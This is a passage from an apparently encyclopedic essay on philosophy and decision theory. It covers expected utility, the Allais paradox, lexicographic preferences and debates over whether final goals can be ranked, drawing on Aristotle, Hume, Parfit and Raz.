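where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under L and M. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Disagreement about the theorem is therefore about whether people satisfy the axioms, or ought to.

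### Building the function

We give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. (If they tie, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, and every utility can be 0.) For any outcome x in between, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. We then set u(x) = p.

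There is only one such p, because independence implies that the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome. A ticket with a 60% chance of Cardiff and one with a 50% chance both give Cardiff on 50% of the draws and Amsterdam on another 40%. On the remaining 10%, the 60% ticket gives Cardiff and the 50% ticket gives Amsterdam. By independence, Mira's preference between the tickets must match her preference between the two cities.

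Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket with a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok has a utility of 0.7. Another lottery gives her a 20% chance of Cardiff, a 50% chance of Bangkok and a 30% chance of Amsterdam. Independence means we can replace Bangkok with the ticket without making the lottery better or worse for her. The only possible prizes are then Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. This equals the original lottery's expected utility, which is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55.

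We can convert every lottery this way into a ticket for the best outcome. Because Mira's preferences are transitive, she ranks any two lotteries the same way she ranks their tickets, and she prefers the ticket with the higher chance. So her answer about Bangkok determines her preferences between all the lotteries on the three cities. With ten outcomes that do not all tie, eight such answers would be enough.

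### One ranking, many goals

Lena ranks the cities as Mira does, but she would give up a guaranteed trip to Bangkok for any gamble with more than a 20% chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise. Her utilities are 1 for Cardiff, 0.2 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. Without gambles, she and Mira would always pick the same city from those available, so nobody could tell their preferences apart by watching those choices.

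Mira and Lena must now each choose between Bangkok and a fair coin toss for Cardiff or Amsterdam. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for both. Mira takes Bangkok, which is worth 0.7 to her, and Lena takes the toss, because Bangkok is worth only 0.2 to her. They would also choose differently if the chance of Cardiff were any other value between 20% and 70%.

Mira and Lena differ in the rate at which they trade one chance for another. To give up one percentage point of the chance of Cardiff, Mira needs about 1.4 more points of Bangkok and Lena needs 5, with the chance of Amsterdam falling by the difference. Each woman's rate is the same whatever lottery she starts from. MIT OpenCourseWare shows this with a diagram in which each point is a lottery over three outcomes and each line joins lotteries between which an agent is indifferent. Under independence the lines are straight and parallel,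 and Mira's have a different slope from Lena's because their rates differ.

If a goal includes preferences over lotteries, there are many more goals than the thirteen rankings of three cities. Each of the six rankings without ties now covers a different goal for every number between 0 and 1, while the seven rankings with ties still give one goal each. We could order the goals that share Mira's ranking by that number, from those in which Bangkok is barely better than Amsterdam to those in which it is almost as good as Cardiff. This linear order would not run from worse goals to better ones, because nothing in the theorem makes it better to have Mira's goal than Lena's.

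### What survives a change of scale

We chose 0 and 1 for convenience. If we multiply all of Mira's utilities by a positive number a and add a constant b, the expected utility of every lottery is also multiplied by a and increased by b, because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1. The lotteries keep the same ranking, so the new numbers represent her preferences just as well.

No other change is possible. Suppose a function v also represents Mira's preferences over lotteries. She is indifferent between Bangkok and the 70% ticket, so v must give them the same value:

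v(Bangkok) = 0.7v(Cardiff) + 0.3v(Amsterdam) = v(Amsterdam) + 0.7[v(Cardiff) − v(Amsterdam)].

The same reasoning applies to any outcome x, with u(x) in place of 0.7. So v(x) = au(x) + b, where a = v(Cardiff) − v(Amsterdam), which is positive, and b = v(Amsterdam). Once we have chosen numbers for the best and worst outcomes, her preferences determine the rest. If Amsterdam is 20 and Cardiff is 30, Bangkok must be 27.

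The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility notes that temperature scales work the same way. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 9/5 and add 32. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F. But a rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 5°C to 10°C on either scale.

For Mira, the step from Bangkok up to Cardiff is 3/7 of the step from Amsterdam up to Bangkok, whether we calculate it as 0.3/0.7 or as 3/7 on the scale from 20 to 30. This ratio reflects the odds at which she will risk a trip to Bangkok for a chance of Cardiff. The claim that Bangkok is twice as good as Amsterdam has no such meaning, because we could make it true or false by moving the zero. We also can't use the numbers, even with lotteries, to show that Mira likes Bangkok more than Lena does.

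Without lotteries, the square roots of Mira's utilities (1, about 0.84 and 0) would represent her ranking equally well. Once lotteries are included, these numbers represent the preferences of a different person, who would give up Bangkok only for at least an 84% chance of Cardiff.

All of this takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) removed that assumption by deriving both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts with uncertain results.

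### Allais's objection to independence

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais informally gave Savage one or more choice problems, and his answers violated the expected-utility rule. The best-known problem, which Allais published the next year, involves two separate choices. The table shows them as draws from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

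| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Option B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Option C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Option D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Allais expected a very prudent person to choose A over B, because A guarantees a fortune, but D over C, because both are long shots and D has the much larger prize. No utility function allows this pair of choices. If A is better than B, then

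u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). If D is better than C, then

0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves the opposite inequality.

The table shows why independence is the axiom in doubt. A and B have the same prize on tickets 12 to 100, and C and D also match each other on those tickets. If we cover up that column, A looks the same as C, and B the same as D. Someone who ignores what her options have in common must therefore choose either A and C or B and D.

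Sources differ on how often people choose A and D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility attributes these preferences to most people, but Mongin's figures are mostly lower. In a poll that Allais began in 1952, 46% of answers to this problem violated the rule, though his respondents were not a systematic sample. Across five studies between 1968 and 1979, none with more than 72 subjects, the rate ranged from 27% to 61%, with most results between 27% and 42%. The 61% came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who chose their prizes carefully. They offered 2,400 for certain against a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In most of the studies, a majority obeyed the rule. But the people who broke it mostly chose A and D rather than B and C, which would be surprising if they were just making random mistakes.

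The experiments do not prove that independence is the axiom that fails. We can derive the contradiction from independence only if we treat B as an 11% chance of a further lottery plus an 89% chance of 100 million. A subject who sees B and this compound lottery as different gambles may be violating the principle of compound lotteries instead. Mongin suggests that theorists have mostly blamed independence partly because alternatives to expected utility are easier to develop if they keep the compound lottery principle.

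Allais used the example to argue that a rational person could choose A and D, not to refute a theory about behaviour. The economist Paul Samuelson, who defended expected utility at the Paris conference, had already conceded there that it was not empirically valid and argued only that rational people should follow it. Defenders of independence reply that a person who chooses A and D is letting tickets 12 to 100 affect her choice, even though her choice has no effect on what those tickets pay.

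Others accept the choices and change the description of the prizes. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million causes regret that winning nothing in a long shot does not. If "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome with its own utility, then B and D no longer match on ticket 1, and the contradiction disappears. John Broome and several others have defended versions of this reply. Without some limit on which differences count, the reply has the same weakness as the redescription of lying to the booking clerk.

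Lara Buchak instead changes the rule for combining utilities. In her theory, an agent has a risk function r as well as a utility function. The agent starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds the utility gained from each possible improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. Suppose that r(p) = p² and that the utilities of 0, 100 million and 500 million are 0, 1 and 2. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent chooses A. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so the agent chooses D. The agent assigns winning nothing the same utility in every gamble, with no separate outcome for regret, but gives bad outcomes more weight than expected utility does.

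Mongin concludes that a liking for certainty is neither rational nor irrational, much like a taste for one good over another, so Allais's example can be used to defend people who choose A and D but not to show that they should. That seems right if rationality is only consistency and consistency does not require independence. Allais's opponents think consistency does require independence, and their main argument, covered later, is about what happens to people who choose A and D when they face a series of choices.

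### Outcomes that no chance can outweigh

Continuity fails for anyone who gives one thing absolute priority. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note. This is a good reason to doubt what people say about their priorities, but it doesn't rule out every case of absolute priority. Pascal took eternal life to have infinite value, and some moral theories forbid killing an innocent person whatever else is at stake.

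In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed how the theorem changes without continuity. According to Nakamura, he was the first to extend expected utility to lexicographic preferences. Each outcome gets a series of utilities, as in Chipman's proposal. Blume et al. explain in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty* that each gamble then has a series of expected utilities, one for each level of a hierarchy, and the agent compares gambles in dictionary order.

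Suppose a traveller puts survival first and considers the city only to break ties. Her utilities are (1, 1) for Cardiff, (1, 0) for Amsterdam and (0, 0) for dying on the way. A ticket with a 99.9999% chance of Cardiff and a 0.0001% chance of death has expected utilities of (0.999999, 0.999999). She prefers a guaranteed trip to Amsterdam, because its survival utility of 1 is higher than the ticket's 0.999999. She keeps that preference until the chance of Cardiff reaches 100%, when she strictly prefers the ticket. No probability makes her indifferent, so her preferences violate continuity, although they satisfy the other three axioms.

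With only three outcomes, she has an ordinary utility function for the outcomes. But she has none for the lotteries over them, for the same reason that Tom has none for his holidays. Here the chance of survival takes the place of safety. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives Hausner's result more directly, obtaining the levels of the hierarchy by sorting an agent's differences in preference into classes. McCarthy and colleagues later showed that a representation with many components is still possible when completeness is also dropped, provided a strong form of independence holds.

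Giving one goal absolute priority leaves the others with little influence. Almost any two journeys differ slightly in their risk of death, so this traveller's taste in cities would hardly ever affect where she went. A rule against killing innocents has the same problem, since many acts carry a tiny chance of killing one. The issue has come up recently in debates about climate policy. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches (2021) used lexicographic utility to make sense of the precautionary principle, the idea that policymakers should err on the side of caution. H. Orri Stefánsson objected in 2024 that the theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, and its defenders replied in 2025.

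The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* proposes keeping the original theorem by taking "indifferent" to mean that the agent doesn't care enough to give up any chance of something more important. The traveller would then count as indifferent between Cardiff and Amsterdam when her life is at stake, and as preferring Cardiff when it is not. She would have a utility function in each context, but no single function for all of them.

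### A pattern of choice or a quantity in the agent

Decision theorists disagree about what a utility function describes, even for an agent who satisfies all four axioms. Formalists see it as a convenient summary of her preferences. On this view, Bangkok having a utility of 0.7 for Mira just means that she would trade it for a ticket with a better than 70% chance of Cardiff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility associates this position with mid-century theorists such as Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi and with most economists today. Psychological realists, including Allais and Paul Weirich, hold that utility corresponds to something real, such as how strongly she desires each outcome. Some realists think her preferences fully determine this quantity, while others think there is further evidence about it, such as her introspection.

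Allais tried to measure strength of preference without lotteries. In a questionnaire, he asked people whether their preference for inheriting 10 million francs over nothing was stronger than their preference for 150 million over 10 million. He denied that the utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem measured this strength. Other theorists agreed, but saw no need for a theory of choice to measure it.

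The same entry illustrates the realists' case with two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys every cup as much as the last but hates to risk going without. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory can represent this preference only by having the second cup add less utility than the first. That is accurate for the drinker with the low tolerance, but it seems false of the other.

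Matthew Rabin (2000) made a similar point about money. Suppose someone who maximizes expected utility would turn down a coin toss to lose $100 or win $110, no matter how wealthy they were. Rabin proved that this person must also turn down a coin toss to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. Many people might refuse the small bet, but it is hard to believe they would refuse the large one if the prize were a billion dollars. So their caution about small bets probably doesn't come from the way they value money.

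Experiments are also a problem for formalists, who can say that the theory never claimed to explain why people choose as they do. Allais noticed in his poll, and later studies confirmed, that the same person's answers yield different utility curves depending on the kind of choice the experimenter offers. If people followed the expected-utility rule, every kind of choice would give the same curve. No single function summarizes these people's choices, let alone measures their desires.

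For a formalist, Mira and Lena's different answers about Bangkok mean that their goals differ, since a goal is just a pattern of preference. In Buchak's theory, the answers could instead differ mainly because the two women feel differently about risk. If Mira's risk function is p², her 70% ticket is worth 0.49, and if Lena's is the square root of p, her 20% ticket is worth about 0.45. Both would then place Bangkok roughly halfway between Amsterdam and Cardiff. We cannot tell from their answers about Bangkok which description is right, but we could tell from choices like Allais's, because agents with those risk functions would violate independence somewhere.

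## The view that there is one complete ranking of goals

Utility theory can show that Mira and Lena have different goals, but it gives no reason to think that one goal is better. Some philosophers hold that every goal has a place in a single ranking from worse to better. They must defend two claims. The first is that some final goals are better than others in themselves, whatever anyone thinks of them. The second is that the ranking has no gaps, so for any two goals, either one is better or they are equally good. Many philosophers accept the first claim and reject the second.

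### Aristotle's hierarchy of ends

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, opens by observing that every craft and action seems to aim at some good. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship and military strategy at victory. Some of these ends serve others. The bridle-maker works for the rider, and in war the rider works for the general. Aristotle holds that the higher end is more worth choosing than the ones beneath it, because people pursue the lower ends for its sake.

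In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that we cannot choose everything for the sake of something further, because our desires would then be empty and pointless. So if there is something that we want for its own sake, and we want everything else for the sake of it, that must be the highest good. Later in the same book he identifies it as *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness or flourishing. He says we would choose honour, pleasure and understanding even if they led to nothing else, but we also choose them because we think they will make us happy, whereas nobody chooses happiness in order to get honour or pleasure.

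Aristotle uses this hierarchy to criticize what people ultimately want. He says a life spent making money cannot be the best life, because wealth is only useful for getting other things. A miser who wants money for its own sake has therefore mistaken a means for an end.

Critics have long accused Aristotle of wrongly inferring that all chains of purposes stop at the same place because each one stops somewhere. Every road can lead somewhere without all roads leading to the same town. His defenders point out that he says only "if" there is a single end, and that he argues for one later, when he discusses happiness. Some of them, including J. L. Ackrill, read him as saying that happiness includes the other things we want for their own sake, such as pleasure and honour.

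Even if Aristotle is right about the highest good, his hierarchy is only a partial ranking with a best member. Bridle-making and shipbuilding may both serve the general, but neither serves the other, so the hierarchy does not order them. Pleasure and honour both come below happiness, and again neither is for the sake of the other. Aristotle might not have wanted a complete ranking, since in the same book he argues against Plato that honour, wisdom and pleasure are good in different ways and share no single property of goodness.

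### Hume's denial

David Hume agrees with Aristotle that explanations of why we want something must end somewhere, but he thinks that reason plays no part in determining where. In an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says that he wants to stay healthy. When asked why, he says that sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he has no answer.

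In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that a desire cannot be false or conflict with reason. Reasoning discovers what is true and what is false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a desire does not represent anything. On Hume's account, we can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or if the person has chosen means that will not work. Someone who makes neither mistake can prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger without being unreasonable.

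Hume thought that some characters were better than others, but he traced those judgements to human sentiment. On his view, people can rank goals by how they feel about them, but there is no ranking that reason could discover and that would hold whatever anyone felt.

Philosophers also attach Hume's name to the claim that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom calls this the Humean theory of motivation. The theory is compatible with a ranking of goals, because a desire could be necessary for action and still be a bad one to have.

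### Pain on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, whereas Hume held that reasoning is only about beliefs. Parfit concludes that a desire can be irrational because it gives us no reason to act on it. By "irrational" he means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. Someone's reason for reading a book, for example, is seldom just that she wants to, but that the book is witty or explains how a war began. A desire is open to criticism if nothing about its object makes that object worth wanting.

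Parfit exempts a large class of desires from the charge of irrationality. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is making a mistake. Many people cannot bear the squeak of chalk, though they don't mind very similar noises. He even defends the whim of wanting there to be parsley on the moon, an example he takes from Thomas Nagel. He thinks the charge is most plausible when people choose between pains they already know they will dislike.

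Parfit describes a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man prefers an operation on Tuesday to one on Wednesday, though he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt far more and that he will be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is only a convention of the calendar, and he isn't doing penance or trying to toughen himself. Parfit concludes that the man prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, and that this is irrational.

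If the man's indifference is a fault, it is one regardless of what else he wants, because it is not a poor means to some further end. A goal that includes the indifference is then worse than an otherwise identical goal without it, and this one pair is enough to show that final goals can differ in merit.

Sharon Street, who thinks that reasons depend on what a person already values, defends the man. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she begins by distinguishing two ways to fill in the story. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting the operation he arranged. His desires then conflict over time, since his earlier selves make sure that his Tuesday self suffers. This fits Parfit's description, since the man does care about pain during a Tuesday. It also gives a follower of Hume another explanation of why the man seems irrational.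 Perhaps we are reacting to the conflict between his desires at different times, which we can notice without ranking anyone's ends.

That explanation works less well for another of Parfit's characters, who cares greatly about people living within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously after a flood nearby, but would not help the same victims if they lived a mile and a quarter away. He cares less about the others, rather than following a policy to limit his spending, and he need never regret it. Parfit thinks this is irrational too, although he would not say so of someone who favoured his own community, or even of someone who cared about nobody else. The one-mile cutoff is arbitrary because it marks no difference in the suffering.

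*Examples of irrational desires* (2007) describes the Tuesday man as incoherent because he fails to treat like cases alike. Hume's followers could accept this criticism if it concerned only the form of his preferences, but coherence cannot settle which cases are alike. The man consistently treats all future Tuesday pains one way and all other future pains another. To find fault with him, we have to add that the day of the week makes no difference to how much a pain matters. That is a claim about what is worth caring about, and Hume denied that reason could establish any such claim.

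So the example makes Hume's position harder to accept without disproving it. Most people find it very hard to believe that nothing is wrong with the man, but Hume's followers can reply that this is because we all hate pain ourselves, and that a species with other feelings might see nothing odd in him.

Parfit later separated two questions that the example combines. In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), he holds that what we have reason to do depends on the facts, while whether we are rational depends on our beliefs. A guest who wrongly believes that the hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, though she has no reason to. The Tuesday man has no false belief to excuse him, because he knows all the relevant facts. Reasons are more useful than rationality for ranking goals, since a person may have a bad goal without being irrational.

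Examples like these show that some goals are worse than others, but not how most pairs of goals compare. Parfit also argues that wanting to help other people, to create a masterpiece or to make a great discovery is no less rational than wanting one's own life to go well. He does not try to rank these desires against each other. The second claim therefore needs a separate argument.

### Regan's argument from choice

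Donald Regan defended complete comparability in a 1997 essay. He used "good" as the philosopher G. E. Moore did, for a single property that cannot be reduced to natural properties such as pleasantness. *How to Be a Moorean* (Regan 2003) defends Moore's wider position. Regan based his case for comparability on what rational choice requires. If one of two options is better, a person has grounds for choosing it. If they are equally good, she can pick either, because nothing of value depends on which. But if neither is better and they are not equal, the choice seems to matter, yet she has no grounds for choosing one over the other. Regan did not think that such a choice could be fully rational.

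Joseph Raz and others reply that reasons often make several options acceptable without determining which to choose, and that people then simply choose one. Also, even if the argument shows that we would need a complete ranking to have adequate grounds for every choice, it doesn't show that we have such grounds.

### Comparability and the grammar of "better"

Regan's argument concerns one sense of one word. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend a principle about every comparative expression in ordinary language, including "taller", "funnier" and "more just" as well as "better". They call the principle Comparability. Writing F for any suitable adjective, it is:

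If x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then at least one of them is at least as F as the other.

Something is F-assessable if it is at least as F as itself. The square root of two has no height, so it is odd to call it as tall as anything, even itself. Comparability covers only assessable things, so it does not require the square root of two to be taller than, shorter than or as tall as the Eiffel Tower. The adjective must also keep the same meaning throughout. A seminar and Fifth Avenue can both be long, but one in time and the other in space, so neither has to be at least as long as the other.

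Comparability ranks goals only if they are assessable as better or worse, and only in a single sense of "good". If final goals cannot be better or worse in themselves, as Hume's followers hold, Comparability does not rank them, just as it does not rank the square root of two. But a goal is assessable if it is at least as good as one other thing, or one other thing is at least as good as it, and Comparability then ranks it against every other assessable goal. So a defender of the complete ranking who can establish one such comparison for each goal, as Parfit tries to do for the Tuesday man's, can derive the rest from Comparability. These comparisons must all use "good" in the same sense, however, and a goal may be good morally or good for the person who has it. Comparability does not show that there is an overall sense that combines these.

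Dorr and colleagues support the principle with inferences that almost everyone accepts. If Tom's essay isn't as good as Lena's, then Lena's is better. If Tom's essay is no worse than Lena's, then it is at least as good. Both inferences would fail if the essays were incomparable, meaning that both are assessable but neither is at least as good as the other. Tom's wouldn't be as good as Lena's, but Lena's wouldn't be better. Tom's would also be no worse than Lena's without being at least as good. Anyone who believes in incomparable essays therefore has to explain why these inferences seem so secure.

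Carelessness with the word "not" can't explain these inferences. Nobody thinks that if a carburettor isn't part of a computer, the computer must be part of the carburettor. The fact that the inferences are usually right isn't enough to explain them either. Most food isn't pecan pie, but nobody thinks it follows logically from something's being food that it isn't a pecan pie.

A more promising explanation is that the word "better" takes for granted that the two things are comparable, just as the question "Where is Tom's Ferrari?" takes for granted that he has one. The inferences would then be safe whenever the premises were appropriate. Dorr and colleagues test this with remarks such as "Even if Tom's essay is better than Lena's, he will only get an A−". If "better" took comparability for granted, a teacher who suspected that the essays were incomparable should find this remark odd, but it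 seems perfectly acceptable.

One weakness in the evidence, noticed by a referee, is that the first inference is less compelling if we start with "It is not the case that Tom's essay is as good as Lena's". Dorr and colleagues suggest that people hear this wording as rejecting the remark, perhaps because it is too confident, rather than as denying that it is true. But the difference may instead mean that "isn't as good as" normally conveys more than a bare denial.

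Dorr and colleagues also have to make an exception for phrases that join two adjectives. *Reasons and Persons* is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. They argue that this phrase expresses two comparisons at once and is not a true comparative. Someone who believes the ranking has gaps could say that "better" also expresses several comparisons when it covers several kinds of value. But "good" is a single adjective, and inferences with "better" sound as secure as those with "taller", so she would have to explain why "better" seems to express only one comparison.

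### Strong Monotonicity

Another argument starts from the inference that if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Applied to value, the principle is that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Dorr and colleagues call the general pattern Strong Monotonicity and use it to argue that any incomparability would have absurd consequences.

Philosophers who believe in incomparability often give the example of a career as a clarinettist and a career as a lawyer. They hold that neither career is better and that the two are not equally good, even if the clarinettist earns $10 more. On this view, two clarinet careers that differ by $10 in pay are both incomparable with the same legal career. If that is true at one salary for the clarinettist, it seems likely to be true at others, given a suitable legal career for each.

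Suppose we lower the clarinettist's salary $10 at a time, from a career that is clearly good to one that is clearly not. At some step, a good career must be followed by one that is not good. Now suppose that some legal career is incomparable with both. If the legal career is good, then by Strong Monotonicity it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career. If it is not good, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the supposition. So if every $10 step had such a legal career, either all of the clarinet careers would be good or none would.

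Someone could answer that incomparability is common but never occurs between a good career and one that falls short of good, but that would be a strange coincidence. A clarinettist's career just below the line is better than a lawyer's in some ways and worse in others, much as one just above the line is. The same argument applies to "very good" and "one of the best". Since speakers can draw the line for "very good" in many different places, few pairs of careers could be incomparable.

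The other option is to reject Strong Monotonicity. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) replies to the arguments that depend on it and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. Even if the reply succeeds, the inference from "isn't as good as" to "worse than" would still need an explanation.

An argument in *The possibility of undistinguishedness* (Gustafsson, 2023) suggests how Strong Monotonicity might fail. Gustafsson assumes that good things are better than neutral things, bad things are worse, and all neutral things are equally good. Suppose something is incomparable with a neutral thing because it is better in one respect and worse in another. It cannot be good, bad or neutral, since it would then be better than, worse than or as good as the neutral thing. Gustafsson calls it undistinguished.

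An invented example shows the effect on Strong Monotonicity. Each goal gets one score for the knowledge it would bring and another for the happiness, with (0, 0) as neutral. One goal is better than another if and only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one, and a goal is good if it is better than neutral. A goal that scores (1, 1) is good, while a goal that scores (5, −4) is not, because it is incomparable with neutral. But the (1, 1) goal is not better than the (5, −4) goal, because it brings less knowledge. Strong Monotonicity therefore fails, although every good goal is still better than every neutral or bad one.

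Gustafsson also gives everyday examples, such as films that are neither good nor bad but differ slightly in quality. These show that things in the middle category need not be equally good, but someone could still rank all the mediocre films in order, so the examples don't show that anything is incomparable. The inference also remains attractive when we keep the middle category in mind. If Cassidy is happy and Riley is neither happy nor unhappy, Cassidy still seems happier. People who reject Strong Monotonicity must therefore accept that a good goal may fail to be better than one that is not good, which counts against their view. Those who keep it, along with Comparability, must explain why so many comparisons seem to have no answer. Dorr and colleagues attribute this mainly to vagueness in words like "better".

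### What the principle implies about preferences

Comparability would also affect whether one person's preferences form a ranking. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, argue that to prefer tea to coffee is to like tea more, and that since "like more" is a comparative, anyone who has some preferences about each of two things must prefer one of them or be indifferent. They point out that Irish speakers usually express a preference for tea by saying that it is "better with me", and that Finnish speakers say they like it more.

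On this account, everyone's preferences are complete, not only those of rational people. They are also transitive, because "more" is transitive. Mira must either prefer one of Bangkok and Amsterdam to the other or be indifferent between them, and her preferences among the three cities cannot form a cycle. Someone who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda has a preference, or is indifferent, without knowing it.

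Dorr and colleagues accept that some readers will see this as a reason to reject Comparability. The conclusion also depends on equating preferring with liking more. If preferences are dispositions to choose, as some economists hold, a person could be disposed to choose in a cycle, regardless of the grammar of "like more".

### What a complete ranking would contain

If both claims are true, every final goal has a place in one ranking, but several goals may share a place. For example, counting the sand on Boracay and counting the sand on the next island are probably equally good goals. The ranking would then have ties and would not be a linear order. It might also have no highest member, because a ranking of infinitely many goals can rise without end, so Aristotle's view that there is a highest good would be a further claim.

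A complete ranking of goals could exist even if nobody could work out where a goal stood in it. Similarly, Dorr and colleagues are willing to accept that a single cent can make the difference between a good career and one that is not good, and they do not suggest that anyone could find out which cent it is.

The ranking also wouldn't have to come with numbers, because a ranking of uncountably many goals may not fit on a number line. Suppose the true ranking ordered goals by respect for other people, with beauty used only to break ties. If both qualities could vary by arbitrarily small amounts in every combination, no utility function would represent the ranking, for the same reason that none represents Tom's preferences about safety and comfort.

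If the ranking had a utility function, the numbers would be ordinal unless something else fixed the size of the differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values notes that we can correctly judge one thing better than another even when nobody could measure how much better. The theorem about lotteries provides such measurements for one agent's preferences among outcomes. To get them for goals in the same way, we would also need to rank gambles over which goal an agent will have.

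## The view that some valuable things cannot be ranked against each other

The choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz argued that the careers can't be equally good, because a slightly better legal career would then be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Since neither career seems better either, he concluded that they are incommensurable. Many philosophers accept his description of the case but explain it differently, and Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, use "incommensurability" to cover all the rival explanations. If Raz is right, and final goals are like careers in this respect, some goals may be better than others even though the full set can't be ranked.

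### The small-improvement argument

Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the same legal career with a salary $1,000 higher. The argument has three premises:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

It follows that A and B are not equally good. Suppose they were. A+ is at least as good as A, and A would be at least as good as B, so by transitivity A+ would be at least as good as B. If B were also at least as good as A+, then A would be at least as good as A+, which contradicts the second premise. So A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third.

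A large enough pay rise might make the legal career better than the musical one, but Raz's test requires only that some possible option be better than one of the two careers without being better than the other.

The argument was originally about preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values, Savage's 1954 book contains a hint of it. Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. In 1974 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa described a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, but who doesn't prefer $1,500 to her virtue. Raz, Parfit and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the argument to value and moral requirements in the 1980s.

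Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the argument also works in reverse. If we assume completeness instead of transitivity, the first premise implies that A and B are equally good, and the other two then imply that transitivity fails. For example, suppose the tea drinker cannot taste a difference of 100 grains of sugar or fewer. Let A be a cup with no sugar, B a cup with 60 grains and A+ a cup with 120. She prefers A+ to A but is indifferent between B and each of the others. All three premises are true of her preferences, which are complete but not transitive.

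Any cup of tea that she can't tell apart from B is within 100 grains of it, so two such cups differ by at most 200 grains. That range can include one improvement that she can taste, but not two in a row. The lawyer's salary, by contrast, could rise several times, by an amount worth having each time, without making law better than music. So a failure to notice small differences doesn't explain Raz's case, although "equally good" might fail to be transitive for some other reason.

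Raleigh concludes that the argument has no force against completeness unless we have a separate reason to trust transitivity more. We have some reason to do so in the case of value, since it is hard to see how "better than" could fail to be transitive. But Dorr and colleagues think the way we use comparative words also supports completeness, so they must reject one of the argument's premises.

### Ignorance

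One way to reject a premise is to say that either one career is better or the two are equally good, but we can't tell which is true. Regan held that in such cases we are entitled to judge only that we are uncertain.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) replies with an example. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. It seems unlikely that one of the original drinks tastes better to you without your knowing it. Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that this might happen, because the memory of the first drink fades before you try the second. Chang answers by changing the example to two dresses that you can see side by side.

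Nobody has the same authority about careers or goals. For these, Chang has another argument, which doesn't rely on a judgement about any particular pair. Suppose that one extra dollar can never turn a legal career from worse than a given musical career into better than it. If we raise the legal salary gradually from very low to very high, the legal career starts out worse and ends up better, so at some salary in between it must be neither. It can't be equally good at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make it worse and 50 cents more would make it better, so one dollar would turn it from worse to better, contrary to the assumption.

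This argument is valid, but people who believe that a ranking exists but is unknown can say that a dollar sometimes makes the difference. Dorr and colleagues already accept that a single cent can separate a good career from one that is not good. The argument therefore persuades only people who cannot believe in such sharp boundaries.

### Vagueness

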